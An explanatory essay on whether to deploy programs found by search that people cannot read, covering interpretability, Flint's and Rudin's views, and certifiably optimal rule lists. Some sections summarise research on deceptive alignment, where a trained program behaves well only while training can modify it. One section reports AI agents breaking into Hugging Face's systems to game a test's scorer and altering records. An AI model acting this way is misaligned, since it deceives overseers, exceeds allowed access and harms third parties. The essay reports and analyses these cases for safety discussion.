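# Deploying programs found by automated search that people cannot read

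## Programs found by search, and why people cannot read them

Program search automatically tries or adjusts candidate programs and keeps those that score best on an objective, which is a number the search is meant to raise or lower. Training a neural network is the most familiar example. People choose the objective and the range of programs the search may consider, but nobody writes the resulting program, and often nobody can read it. A program is unreadable if no person can follow it well enough to predict and justify its behaviour in cases its makers didn't test, even if it does well in every test they gave it.

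Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about when to deploy such programs, especially for high-stakes decisions, where an error can deprive someone of health, liberty, livelihood or life. Some would wait until a person understands the program. Others would use a simpler program if one performs as well, rely on good test results, examine the finished program with special tools, or prove that it cannot do certain things.

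### The parts of a search

To build a spam filter by search, someone first collects 10,000 messages, labels each one as spam or not, and sets the objective, which here is to minimize the number of messages a filter misfiles. They also choose the model class, the set of programs the search may choose from. This might be all lists of up to five rules of the form "if the message contains this word, file it as spam". The search repeatedly constructs a candidate list and scores it on the 10,000 messages. When time runs out, it returns the list with the fewest errors.

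The objective in this example counts only errors. The returned filter is easy to read only because the model class consisted of short lists. If the class also included networks with a million adjustable numbers, the same procedure with the same objective would return whichever network misfiled the fewest messages, whether or not people could read it.

Flint's essay *Search versus design* gives a reason to expect that search will produce programs people cannot read. People who write software keep breaking it into pieces, each with a short and accurate description, because otherwise they get lost. A search that tries programs and scores them does not need these descriptions. Flint points out that the vast majority of valid Python programs are tangles that no software company would accept, so a search that does not favour well-organised programs will most likely find a tangled one. This argument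 relies on counting possible programs, with no measurement behind it, and it does not apply where the objective or the model class favours readable programs.

### From blind trial to code-writing AI

Search methods differ in how much each trial contributes to the choice of the next candidate.

Random enumeration makes no use of past trials. It draws programs at random, or goes through them in order, and checks each one. The number of possible programs doubles with every added bit of length. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, strings of 100 bits, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

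Evolution, whether in nature or in a simulation, keeps the candidates that did well and makes altered copies of them. Past scores do not guide the alterations themselves.

Gradient training, the method behind neural networks, gets more information from each trial. It calculates whether slightly increasing each adjustable number in the program would raise or lower the error, then changes all the numbers slightly in the directions that lower it. This requires programs that respond smoothly to small changes. The programs that gradient training produces consist of numbers largely because a number can change by a hundredth and a word of source code cannot.

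AI systems that write code are at the far end of the range of search methods. They draft source code, run it, and revise it using the error messages, the test results and what they have learned about programming. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an internal test in which the company's model built a simulator of human walking on top of an anatomical model with 402 muscle components. The model then refined the controller that moves the simulated body over 167 assignments and 420 reviews. The body at first collapsed within seconds but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds without a break. The company reported these results itself. The test also shows that one search can contain another, since gradient training had produced the code-writing model and the simulator contained its own training pipeline.

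### Exclusive-or in nine numbers

Even a very small network shows that a program can work perfectly when people cannot read it. The network's task is exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

The choice of model class limits what a search can find, even for simple functions. The simplest network, a single-layer perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and answers 1 when the total is above zero. *The XOR Problem*, a university course text, calls exclusive-or the simplest function of yes/no inputs that such a network cannot compute. For inputs 0 and 0 the answer must be 0, so b ≤ 0. When exactly one input is 1 the answer must be 1, so w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and because b is not positive, w1 + w2 + b > 0 as well. The perceptron therefore wrongly answers 1 when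 both inputs are 1. *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* (Ma, 2025), a recap of a textbook chapter, explains the same obstacle geometrically. The two cases that call for a 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

A slightly larger class does contain a solution. Put two hidden units between the inputs and the output, each of which passes on its total if that is positive and passes on zero if it is not. Engineers call this operation ReLU and write it max(0, z):

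h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This program is easy to interpret. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on. The unit h2 equals 1 only when both are on, and the output is then the count minus two. The program has nine numbers: four weights into the hidden units, two weights out of them, and three constants, two of which are zero.

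Gradient training could find these numbers from a poor start. Suppose every number is correct except the weight on h2, which is −1.8 instead of −2. The output for inputs 1 and 1 is then 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so raising the weight would increase the error. Lowering the weight by one tenth of the slope takes it to −1.84 and reduces the squared error to 0.0256. Further steps can bring the error as close to zero as needed.

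But −2 is not the only place where training can come to rest. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the rule: for any positive number α, max(0, α·z) equals α·max(0, z). One can therefore multiply everything that flows into a hidden unit by α, divide the weight that leads out of it by α, and leave the network's function exactly as it was. Apply this with 0.37 to the first unit and 1.9 to the second:

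h1 = max(0, 0.37·x1 + 0.37·x2)

h2 = max(0, 1.9·x1 + 1.9·x2 − 1.9)

y = 2.70·h1 − 1.05·h2

The two output weights are 1/0.37 and 2/1.9, rounded. For inputs 1 and 1, the hidden units now give 0.74 and 1.9, and the output is 0.003, which would be zero without the rounding. The truth table is unchanged, and with unrounded weights the output would also be unchanged for every other pair of numbers. But the network no longer has a plain reading, because no unit counts anything any more and neither 2.70 nor 1.05 corresponds to a fact about exclusive-or.

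An objective that measures only error gives both versions the same score, so a search guided by it does not favor the legible one. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) explains that training can even move from one version to the other, because the error stays constant across the whole family of rescaled networks while individual weights drift in size.

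With two hidden units, a reader can undo the rescaling by dividing each unit by its incoming weight. This is harder in larger networks. Swapping their hidden units also leaves the output unchanged, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes further "hidden" weight changes in ReLU networks that preserve the function but are neither rescalings nor swaps. For some network shapes, a sizeable region of the possible weight settings is free of these extra changes. In general, however, a network's function does not determine its weights, and a single weight means very little on its own.

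### From nine numbers to 2.8 trillion

Rescaling would be only a nuisance if networks stayed small. In November 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with nine in the exclusive-or network. Reading them once, at one number per second, would take almost 89,000 years.

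K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights at a time, but reading those would still take some 3,300 years. The model is a further-trained version of K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes as having 93 layers and 896 sub-networks called experts, from which it picks 16 for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The selection changes from token to token, so a reader who understood the weights used for one would face a different set at the next. K3's units also use a more complicated function than max(0, z), so the rescaling rule does not apply to it unchanged, but its weights are still unlabeled.

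### Four reasons a program goes unread

People cannot read a network like this one because its numbers have no evident meaning. They can inspect every number, and the arithmetic that combines them is simple, but nothing in the file connects a given number to a feature of the world or a step of reasoning. Size makes this problem worse but is not its root cause, since the nine-number network has it too.

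A huge computed table is a different case. Each row is clear, since it gives the answer for one set of inputs. Chess programs use such tables for endings with few pieces, which computers have worked out backwards from checkmate. The table for exclusive-or has four rows, so anyone can take it in. But a table for 40 yes/no inputs has 2^40 rows, about 1.1 trillion, and someone who looked up a thousand of them would still not know what pattern the rest follow, or whether they follow one.

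An automated system can also write source code faster than people can read it. Each line may be clear and the whole well organised, so a competent programmer could understand it given enough time. Moonshot AI advertises K3 as able to sustain long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight". If a system of that kind writes 20,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, one day's output takes 100 hours to read, and the backlog grows every day the system runs.

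The remaining reason is secrecy, which can keep people from reading even a simple program. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used widely to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. A company owns the formula, and outsiders cannot look at it. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses "black box" both for proprietary programs and for programs too complicated to comprehend. A court or a legislature can end secrecy by ordering publication, but publication does not make a complicated program easier to understand. For example, Moonshot AI has already published every weight of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and people still cannot read the model.

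### What counts as readable

A readable model is a program whose form is restricted so that a person can follow the computation it performs. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. An automatic search through if-then patterns in the data produced this model, so programs found by search can be readable.

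When people cannot read a program, they often turn to an after-the-fact explanation, frequently made by fitting a second, simpler model to the program's outputs. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches both the program's outputs and the computation that produces them. For example, someone who saw only the exclusive-or network's truth table might explain the network as "take the difference between the inputs and ignore the sign". That formula gives the right output in all four cases, but it is not faithful, because the network adds its inputs rather than comparing them.

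Rudin describes a higher-stakes example of the same failure. In the arrest data she has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race. An explanation that mentions race could therefore reproduce most of the predictions of a program that uses only age and criminal history, and a defendant who read it would be misled about how the program reached its answer.

Unfaithful explanations do their harm under distribution shift, when the cases a program meets in use differ from those it was trained and tested on. Suppose a worn switch begins to send 0.5 where it used to send 0 or 1. When both inputs are 0.5, their difference is zero, so the explanation predicts an output of 0. But the network adds the inputs, gets h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and returns 1. The explanation had passed all four tests, which covered every case anyone expected. A person able to read the first version of the network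 would have predicted the new output correctly by doing the arithmetic.

Readability comes in degrees. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which a person understands how all the variables act together to models with only a light constraint, such as that the output must rise whenever one particular input rises. A lender could rely on that single property and know little else about the program. Readability also depends on length. Rudin cites an old finding from psychology that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, give or take two, so a list of three rules is much easier to read than a list of three thousand.

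Whether a program is readable also depends on who is reading it. Rudin treats interpretability as specific to each field and declines to give a single definition. A model with few variables suits a table of medical records, but using few pixels makes no sense as a way to simplify a photograph. *Search versus design* adds that people understand new things through concepts they already have, so a long description built from familiar ideas can be easier to follow than a short one built from unfamiliar ones. For example, the three lines of the exclusive-or network are clear to someone who has seen max(0, z) before, but someone who hasn't would find "exactly one of the two is on" much easier to follow.

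## The view that a program must be understood before it is trusted

Some researchers hold that good test results cannot justify deploying a program when mistakes would do serious damage. They think someone must also understand the program well enough to explain why it will behave acceptably in untested cases. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) sets out this view, beginning with how people come to trust ordinary engineering. When Flint finds useful code on a website, he works out what it does before copying it into his own program. The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft in the United States, relies on both flight tests and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

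### How design keeps a program understandable

Flint describes design as alternating between two activities, which he calls construction and factorization. In construction, an engineer puts materials together until something works. In factorization, she reorganises the result into parts and gives each part a description short enough to remember in place of its details. Suppose a programmer writes 200 lines that download a file, try again after an error and save the result. Once the lines work, she moves them into a function with the note "downloads this file, or reports failure after three attempts". She can then use the function in other code without remembering how the 200 lines work.

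A programmer who builds for too long without factorizing her code, or dividing it into parts, forgets how it works and starts to misuse it. Flint compares the result to a house where people keep adding new cables and never remove the old ones. Factorizing too early also fails, because engineers learn what their materials do by building with them. A team that divides a system before it has built anything has to guess how to divide it.

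Flint then defines what the process produces. A *helpful story* is a simple and accurate account of an artifact (any made thing, including a program). It is simple if people can grasp it easily, and accurate if treating the artifact as though it really were that simple causes no harm or surprise. An *abstraction layer* is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by only a limited amount of construction. The definition applies in turn to the parts of each part, down to the raw components.

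A car is a comprehensible artifact by this definition. The driver has a simple story about how to use it, the manual has one about the engine, and a mechanic can take the engine apart into pieces that have their own stories. A neural network that distinguishes cats from dogs also has a helpful story, since a user puts in a picture and gets back a label. Flint therefore counts it as an abstraction layer, and a programmer can use it as a component. But it is not a comprehensible artifact, because nobody knows how to divide it into parts that have stories. Before he trusts a sophisticated system, Flint wants to understand much more than what it is for and that it usually works.

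A program can be complicated and still be comprehensible. Flint agrees with Rudin that people should not rely on after-the-fact explanations, but he thinks she asks for too much simplicity. People can understand a screwdriver by looking at it, but they need a good manual to understand a 3D printer. He would accept a complex program if its makers had developed it together with a manual that described how it really works.

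Such a manual must do more than match the program's outputs. Flint discusses an experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained medical diagnosis networks so that a decision tree, a readable chain of yes/no questions, would approximate their answers. On one yes/no task, the tree agreed with the network in about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. In the rest it gave the opposite answer, and a doctor couldn't use it to learn why the network's answer was different.

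Flint also wrote a small program over about five hours, noting every ten minutes what he was doing. When a remote service returned an error code that conventionally means "access forbidden", he spent some time changing how his program logged in. He then discovered that the service returned the same code for any project that did not exist. His story about the service was simple but wrong, and he found the mistake by running the code. One programmer's diary is weak evidence for a theory of design, but it suggests that even designers need tests to find out whether their stories are true.

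### Search without factorization

Flint argues that search constructs a program without factorizing it into parts. Since tangled programs far outnumber tidy ones, he expects search to find a tangled one. He adds that starting from a well-organised network would not help for long, because each training step would probably move it away from the small set of well-organised networks, and the objective does not reward staying organised. People then cannot check the program part by part. They can only test it as a whole, which Flint considers adequate only for simple artifacts.

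Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disputed this in a reply under the essay. He pointed out that biological systems came out of a search and are highly modular at several scales. He expected deep learning to produce fairly modular programs too, since a search gets further when it can change one part without disturbing the others. Flint agreed about modularity but answered that people also need stories about what the parts do, which search does not supply. He gave the example of trees, which have parts and which biologists have studied for centuries without fully understanding them.

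Ngo's reply weakens the counting argument. Training does not draw programs at random, so the rarity of tidy programs is weak evidence about how often training finds one. Flint is left with a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that a search that scores only performance returns a program without documentation, however well organised the program may be.

Another commenter doubted that design does much better, arguing that Isaac Newton could not have worked out how smartphones function if he had been sent a pile of them. Flint replied that Newton should also get the documentation, including any background knowledge it assumes. Some people today understand smartphones by age 30, though they started out knowing no more about them than Newton did. On this account, whether people can understand an artifact depends on its documentation as well as the artifact itself, so Flint wants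 engineers to produce both at once.

### A network that sorts integers

Flint's main example is a task on which testing ought to do well. Someone needs a program that sorts whole numbers, has never heard of a sorting algorithm, and knows that a single wrong output will kill many people. They could train a neural network. They can tell for certain whether a list is in order, they can generate as many training examples as they like, and they know exactly what inputs to expect. The finished network passes every test.

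Flint would still not deploy the network. Any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and good results on those tests do not guarantee good results on longer lists or larger numbers. Before trusting the network, he would trace examples through its layers, write rough code for what each group of units seemed to do, and combine these fragments until he could judge whether the whole was a correct sorting method.

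A hand-written sorting method shows what he would be looking for. The method takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already taken. The numbers taken so far are in order after every insertion, so the whole list is in order once the last number is inserted. This short argument covers lists of any length, including those far too long for anyone to test. A programmer could still make a mistake when writing the method down, but she would know what each line has to do and could check it.

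Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the set-up. If the network had passed several million tests and the inputs in use were sure to resemble those in the tests, he would rather rely on the network than on a person sorting by hand. He thought a system in which no single wrong output is catastrophic would be better still. Flint called the comparison with people a low bar, since people are terrible at repetitive work. He also doubted that engineers can protect a system against the failure of any one part, because ordinary software constantly depends on basic functions, such as finding the larger of two numbers.

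Shah answered that society already applies this standard to nuclear reactors, biosecurity and factory safety. If an engineer proposed a system in which many people die whenever a human clerk misplaces a number, everyone would tell the engineer to redesign it, and he thought they should react the same way when a neural network does the clerk's job. Anyone who wants to hold AI to a higher standard than people should name the difference that justifies it.

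Flint conceded that his example was unrealistic but maintained that some conditions must hold at every step an advanced AI system takes, such as never pushing the atmosphere's temperature outside the range people can survive. He argued that engineers can rarely establish such a condition by testing the whole system from the outside, so they need to see how it works inside. Shah doubted that the danger lies in each small action, because he did not expect a system to work out its goals afresh every time. He worried more that its goals might change in some strange situation, or drift away from what people want as the world changes, and he noted that a human assistant's goals could do the same. He accepted that AI differs in one relevant way, because people will hand over more and more decisions to it. He thought this raises the standard but does not require every output to be correct.

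Programs also differ from clerks in that every copy has the same faults, so all the copies may fail in the same unusual week. Redundancy, the usual protection against human error, helps less when the backup is the same program. Safeguards designed around fallible people may therefore not work for identical machines, though this doesn't justify Flint's demand for a perfect sorter.

### Stories and the reasons a program works

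Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested separating design from search differently, by asking whether an artifact works because of the story about it or because of the evaluation that selected it. The insertion method works because of its story, since the programmer chose each step to keep the numbers taken so far in order, while the sorting network works because of its evaluation, since training kept whatever scored well. Christiano added that most real artifacts work for both reasons, since engineers also test and revise.

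His question raises a problem for attempts to fix search by making it produce explanations. Suppose a search looks for pairs of programs and explanations, and keeps those that score well on performance and clarity. The winning program still works because the search selected it for performance, while its explanation scored well on a separate test. Christiano thought such a pair might be about as unsafe as a program with no explanation.

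Flint at first resisted the idea that a story must play a causal role, arguing that an air conditioner runs just as well without its manual and that the manual only has to be true. But he agreed that searching over pairs of programs and stories would fail, because a search procedure cannot check whether a story accurately describes its program. If people score the stories, the search will favour the ones they find convincing. Flint concluded that the program and its story must be developed together, piece by piece, and he called for research on automating design in that way.

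### Aims that tests do not reveal

A program selected because it scored well on an evaluation may be doing something other than what its makers intended. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine the case in which a search returns a program that itself searches. They call a system an optimizer if it looks through possible actions or plans and picks those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A route planner does this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without comparing options, so it is not an optimizer. The definition concerns a program's internal computation rather than its output, so optimizers and other systems can look alike from outside.

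If training produces an optimizer, there are two objectives. People write the first, which scores candidate programs during training. The second, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective, is inside the finished program and scores its possible actions. Nobody writes this objective; training keeps whichever one leads to good scores on the training cases, and several different ones may do so.

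In their maze example, training rewards a program for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. A program that heads for doors and one that heads for red objects would then get the same score. If the trained program later runs in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the blue doors or steer efficiently to the red objects. The second outcome is worse than ordinary failure under distribution shift, because the program still navigates skillfully but toward the wrong target.

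More varied training mazes would expose this fault, but they might not expose the one in the paper's second example. A program moves around a three-by-three grid for five rounds. The training objective rewards it for reaching corner A, while its internal objective counts visits to corner B over all five rounds. Training can change the program only during the first two rounds. If it goes to B in either of those, training rewrites its objective so that it goes to A from then on, and it visits B only once in total. If it goes to A both times, training leaves it unchanged and it can go to B in all three remaining rounds. A program able to work this out will therefore go to A for as long as training can change it. Longer use strengthens this incentive, since 100 rounds after training would allow 100 visits to B instead of one.

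Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions for this behaviour, which they call deceptive alignment:

- The internal objective must extend beyond the next change to the program.
- The program must represent the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
- It must predict that the threat of modification will eventually end.

The paper separates whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and says that nobody understands well when training produces optimizers at all. It offers arguments and toy examples but no experiments of its own. Its closest real case is human evolution, a search that selected for spreading genes but produced people who care about food and company and sometimes decide not to have children. The paper presents this as an analogy that would not hold up under close scrutiny.

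The argument supports the demand for understanding better than the sorting network does, because it does not require every output to be correct. It also partly answers Shah, who was concerned about a change of goals in unusual circumstances. A program that pursues A in order to reach B later produces the same test results as one that simply pursues A, so only someone who could see what each one computes could tell them apart. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered letting the training process select on a program's internal workings. They judged this not yet feasible because the tools for looking inside were too weak, and warned that the process might have to be better at finding problems than the program was at hiding them.

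### Grown, not designed

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, apply this reasoning to the systems companies now sell. They say that developers grow modern AI rather than design it. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that engineers understand the code that adjusts an AI's numbers, but that the AI is the numbers themselves, which most engineers never look at. They say people confuse the two when they claim that engineers understand AI because they built it.

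According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have said exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. Developers of language models can't do this. People who run AI companies agree with this description, if not with the conclusion drawn from it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has quoted his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and he compares the process to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria.

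In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares writes that if AI were a mature science, developers would ask for a licence to make a system more capable only when they understood it in full detail and could justify why the advance would not be catastrophic. He says researchers could demonstrate such understanding by hand-writing small programs that do part of what a trained model does and that nobody previously knew how to write, or by predicting a model's odd failures before anyone had run into them.

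Soares explains his distrust of testing with a story about Bob. A country considering Bob as its dictator might first let him play dictator of his home town and watch whether he abuses the position. But Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his conduct there is poor evidence of what he would do with a real army. Soares believes that an AI system powerful enough to seize control would likewise face a choice it had never truly had in a laboratory test.

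Soares does not think understanding a program would remove the danger. A theory of how a system works could fit every laboratory result and still fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries, but an engineer who used it for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light would miss the target. This counts against a simple version of the view, in which a program becomes safe once somebody understands it. The understanding must also hold in the conditions where the program is used, and people can be wrong about whether it does.

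A commenter under Soares's essay objected that understanding often comes from building. The Wright brothers started trying to fly before they had settled the theory of steering. They built gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and took their own measurements. They solved the problem of control once they had a glider good enough to practise on. A rule against building something before people understand it may therefore prevent them from gaining that understanding. The objection is weaker against a rule about deployment, since the brothers could learn from a crashed glider without putting passengers in it. Soares would presumably reply that if a sufficiently powerful AI failed, people might not get the chance to learn from the failure and try again.

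The fact that a program was grown rather than designed does not by itself settle whether to trust it. In a discussion under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one commenter grouped trained models with plant varieties and most medicines, rather than with planes, bridges and the Linux operating system. Engineers can readily explain why a bridge behaves as it does, but many drugs have no ready explanation. People still eat the plants and take the drugs. Strictly requiring understanding would also rule out useful programs. Flint himself says that nobody knows how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, though training produces one easily.

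### Looking for a motive at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer.) People were able to piece together what the agents had done, but found it harder to establish why. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

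Four weeks later, outside investigators reached a different conclusion. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve as set. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

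The investigators inferred the motive from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought, rather than from the models' weights. Chain of thought is text in which a model reasons about its task as it works, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a kind of "thinking aloud". In his own summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt reports that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

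An agent looking for answers and an agent studying the scorer might break into the same servers, just as a program looking for doors and one looking for red things take the same path through the training mazes. The agents' written reasoning helped to distinguish these two aims, but the models produced that reasoning themselves, and nobody checked it against the computation that chose their actions. The reasoning is more likely to be honest because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which gave training less opportunity to make them look good. The agents also wrote openly about cheating.

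Wijk and colleagues list further limits. Agents had altered parts of the records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every alteration the investigators noticed was small. There was so much text that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved or run it again under changed conditions. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, although OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training in May.

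The incident resembles the maze with red doors more than the grid with two corners. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and a passing score apparently no longer showed that the agents had done the task it was meant to measure. The agents misbehaved during a test, whereas a deceptively aligned program would have behaved well until the testing was over. However, no one has established that training gave them a lasting aim of passing by any means. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

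The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists closer monitoring of what the models write as they reason among OpenAI's remedies. This may well catch the next group of agents that discuss their plans in plain words. It would not satisfy Flint, who asks for a story that people can check against the parts of the program, because nobody has identified the parts of these models.

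## The view that search should be limited to readable models when they do as well

Cynthia Rudin shares Flint's distrust of programs that nobody understands, but she would act before the search runs, when people choose the model class and can restrict it to programs a person can read. If the best readable program does as well as the best unreadable one, she sees no good reason to use the unreadable one for a high-stakes decision. Her position depends on whether an equally good readable program exists and whether anyone can find it.

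She is most hopeful about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of prior offences. On such data, she writes, complicated methods often predict no better than simple ones once someone has prepared the table properly. She also thinks readability can raise accuracy, because people who can read a model notice what is wrong with their data. Her example is a single project she worked on, which used cable records going back to the 1890s to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed copy of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. By her account, interpreting the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

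### Explaining a model or replacing it

Many researchers would keep the unreadable model and explain it with a second model that people can read. Rudin's main objection is that the explanation may not match the model. If the two give the same answer for every input, people can use the readable one and no longer need the other. If they agree on, say, 90 per cent of inputs, the explanation is wrong about the model on the other 10 per cent. Someone who can't tell whether their case is in that 10 per cent can't trust the explanation, and Rudin concludes that they can't trust the model either.

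That conclusion is too hasty if only the outputs matter. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a given case, and discard the explanation when they don't. But an explanation can pass this check by giving the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, the secret arrest-prediction tool. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. That model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear model cannot fit curved relationships, so it may give weight to race merely because race is correlated with the variables whose effects are curved.

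The argument also assumes that an explanation is a complete substitute for the model. But a statement can be true of a model without reproducing its results. "More debt never improves your score" could be true of a lender's program in every case, yet nobody could use it to compute a score. Rudin objects that partial explanations often leave out what people need. A heat map of the pixels that influenced an image classifier can look almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so it doesn't show how the classifier used those pixels. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. But a better-paid job might also have got her the loan, and the bank doesn't know which change she would find easier.

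The fidelity argument counts against substitutes that people mistake for the original, but not against modest statements that someone has verified. It is a reason to prefer a readable model when one is available, but it does not show that one is available.

### An objective that charges for length

A search restricted to rule lists could still return a list of 3,000 rules. Rudin therefore puts a charge for size into the objective:

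error rate on the training examples + λ × size of the model

The size of a rule list is the number of rules in it, and λ (lambda) is how much accuracy a person is willing to give up to have one fewer rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. In the spam filter described earlier, the rule would have to reduce the number of misclassified messages by at least 100 out of 10,000.

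Suppose a search compares three lists at λ = 0.01:

| List | Rules | Error rate | Charge for size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.360 | 0.02 | 0.380 |
| B | 3 | 0.340 | 0.03 | 0.370 |
| C | 6 | 0.325 | 0.06 | 0.385 |

List B has the lowest total. Its third rule reduces error by two points and adds a penalty of one, whereas C's three further rules reduce error by another point and a half and add a penalty of three. If λ were 0.001, the totals would be 0.362, 0.343 and 0.331, and C's would be the lowest. The data don't determine the right λ. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy a shorter list is worth, and in a court or a hospital that is partly a moral decision.

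The penalty for each rule also limits how long the best list can be. A list with no rules, which gives everyone the more common answer, is wrong at most half the time, so its total is at most 0.5. At λ = 0.01, the penalty alone exceeds 0.5 for any list of more than 50 rules, so the best list never has more than 50, and in practice it has far fewer.

### How CORELS rules out lists it has not tried

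Most programs that build rule lists or decision trees are greedy. They add whichever condition helps most at each step and later remove those that don't help. Rudin objects that this can produce 200 conditions where five would do. When a greedy list predicts badly, its makers also can't tell whether the algorithm missed a better list or no good list exists.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that settles this question. It starts with candidate conditions, such as "more than three prior offences", and builds lists from the front, one rule at a time.

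The method relies on a simple fact about rule lists. The first rule that matches a case decides it, so if the opening rules get someone wrong, no later rule can correct the mistake. Every list with the same opening therefore has a total of at least

(share of all cases that the opening rules get wrong) + λ × (number of opening rules)

Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, λ is 0.01, and the best list so far has a total of 0.34. CORELS then tests an opening of two rules that gets 330 cases wrong. Any list that begins this way has a total of at least 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.35, so CORELS discards all such lists without scoring them. With 122 candidate conditions, this step removes about 1.7 million lists of five rules (120 × 119 × 118), as well as longer ones.

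Angelino and colleagues add further shortcuts. If two openings contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one. If several people have identical entries in the table but different outcomes, any model must get some of them wrong, so CORELS can count those unavoidable errors in advance. On the recidivism data described below, CORELS finished in about a minute with this last shortcut and ran out of memory after more than two hours without it.

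With all the shortcuts, CORELS examined 28 million openings on those data. Without them, it would have had to examine at least 5 × 10^20, which Angelino and colleagues estimate would take 21 million years on a laptop. CORELS usually found the best list within about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) explains that, given enough time and memory, the order in which CORELS explores the openings can change how long the search takes but not the score of the final list.

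The proof shows that the list is optimal only in the sense that no other list made from the same set of candidate conditions has a lower total on the training data at the chosen λ. It doesn't cover new cases, conditions outside that set, or other kinds of model. Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS may have trouble finishing a proof when a table has many relevant, highly correlated columns, and that they did not design it for raw images.

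### Point scores from RiskSLIM

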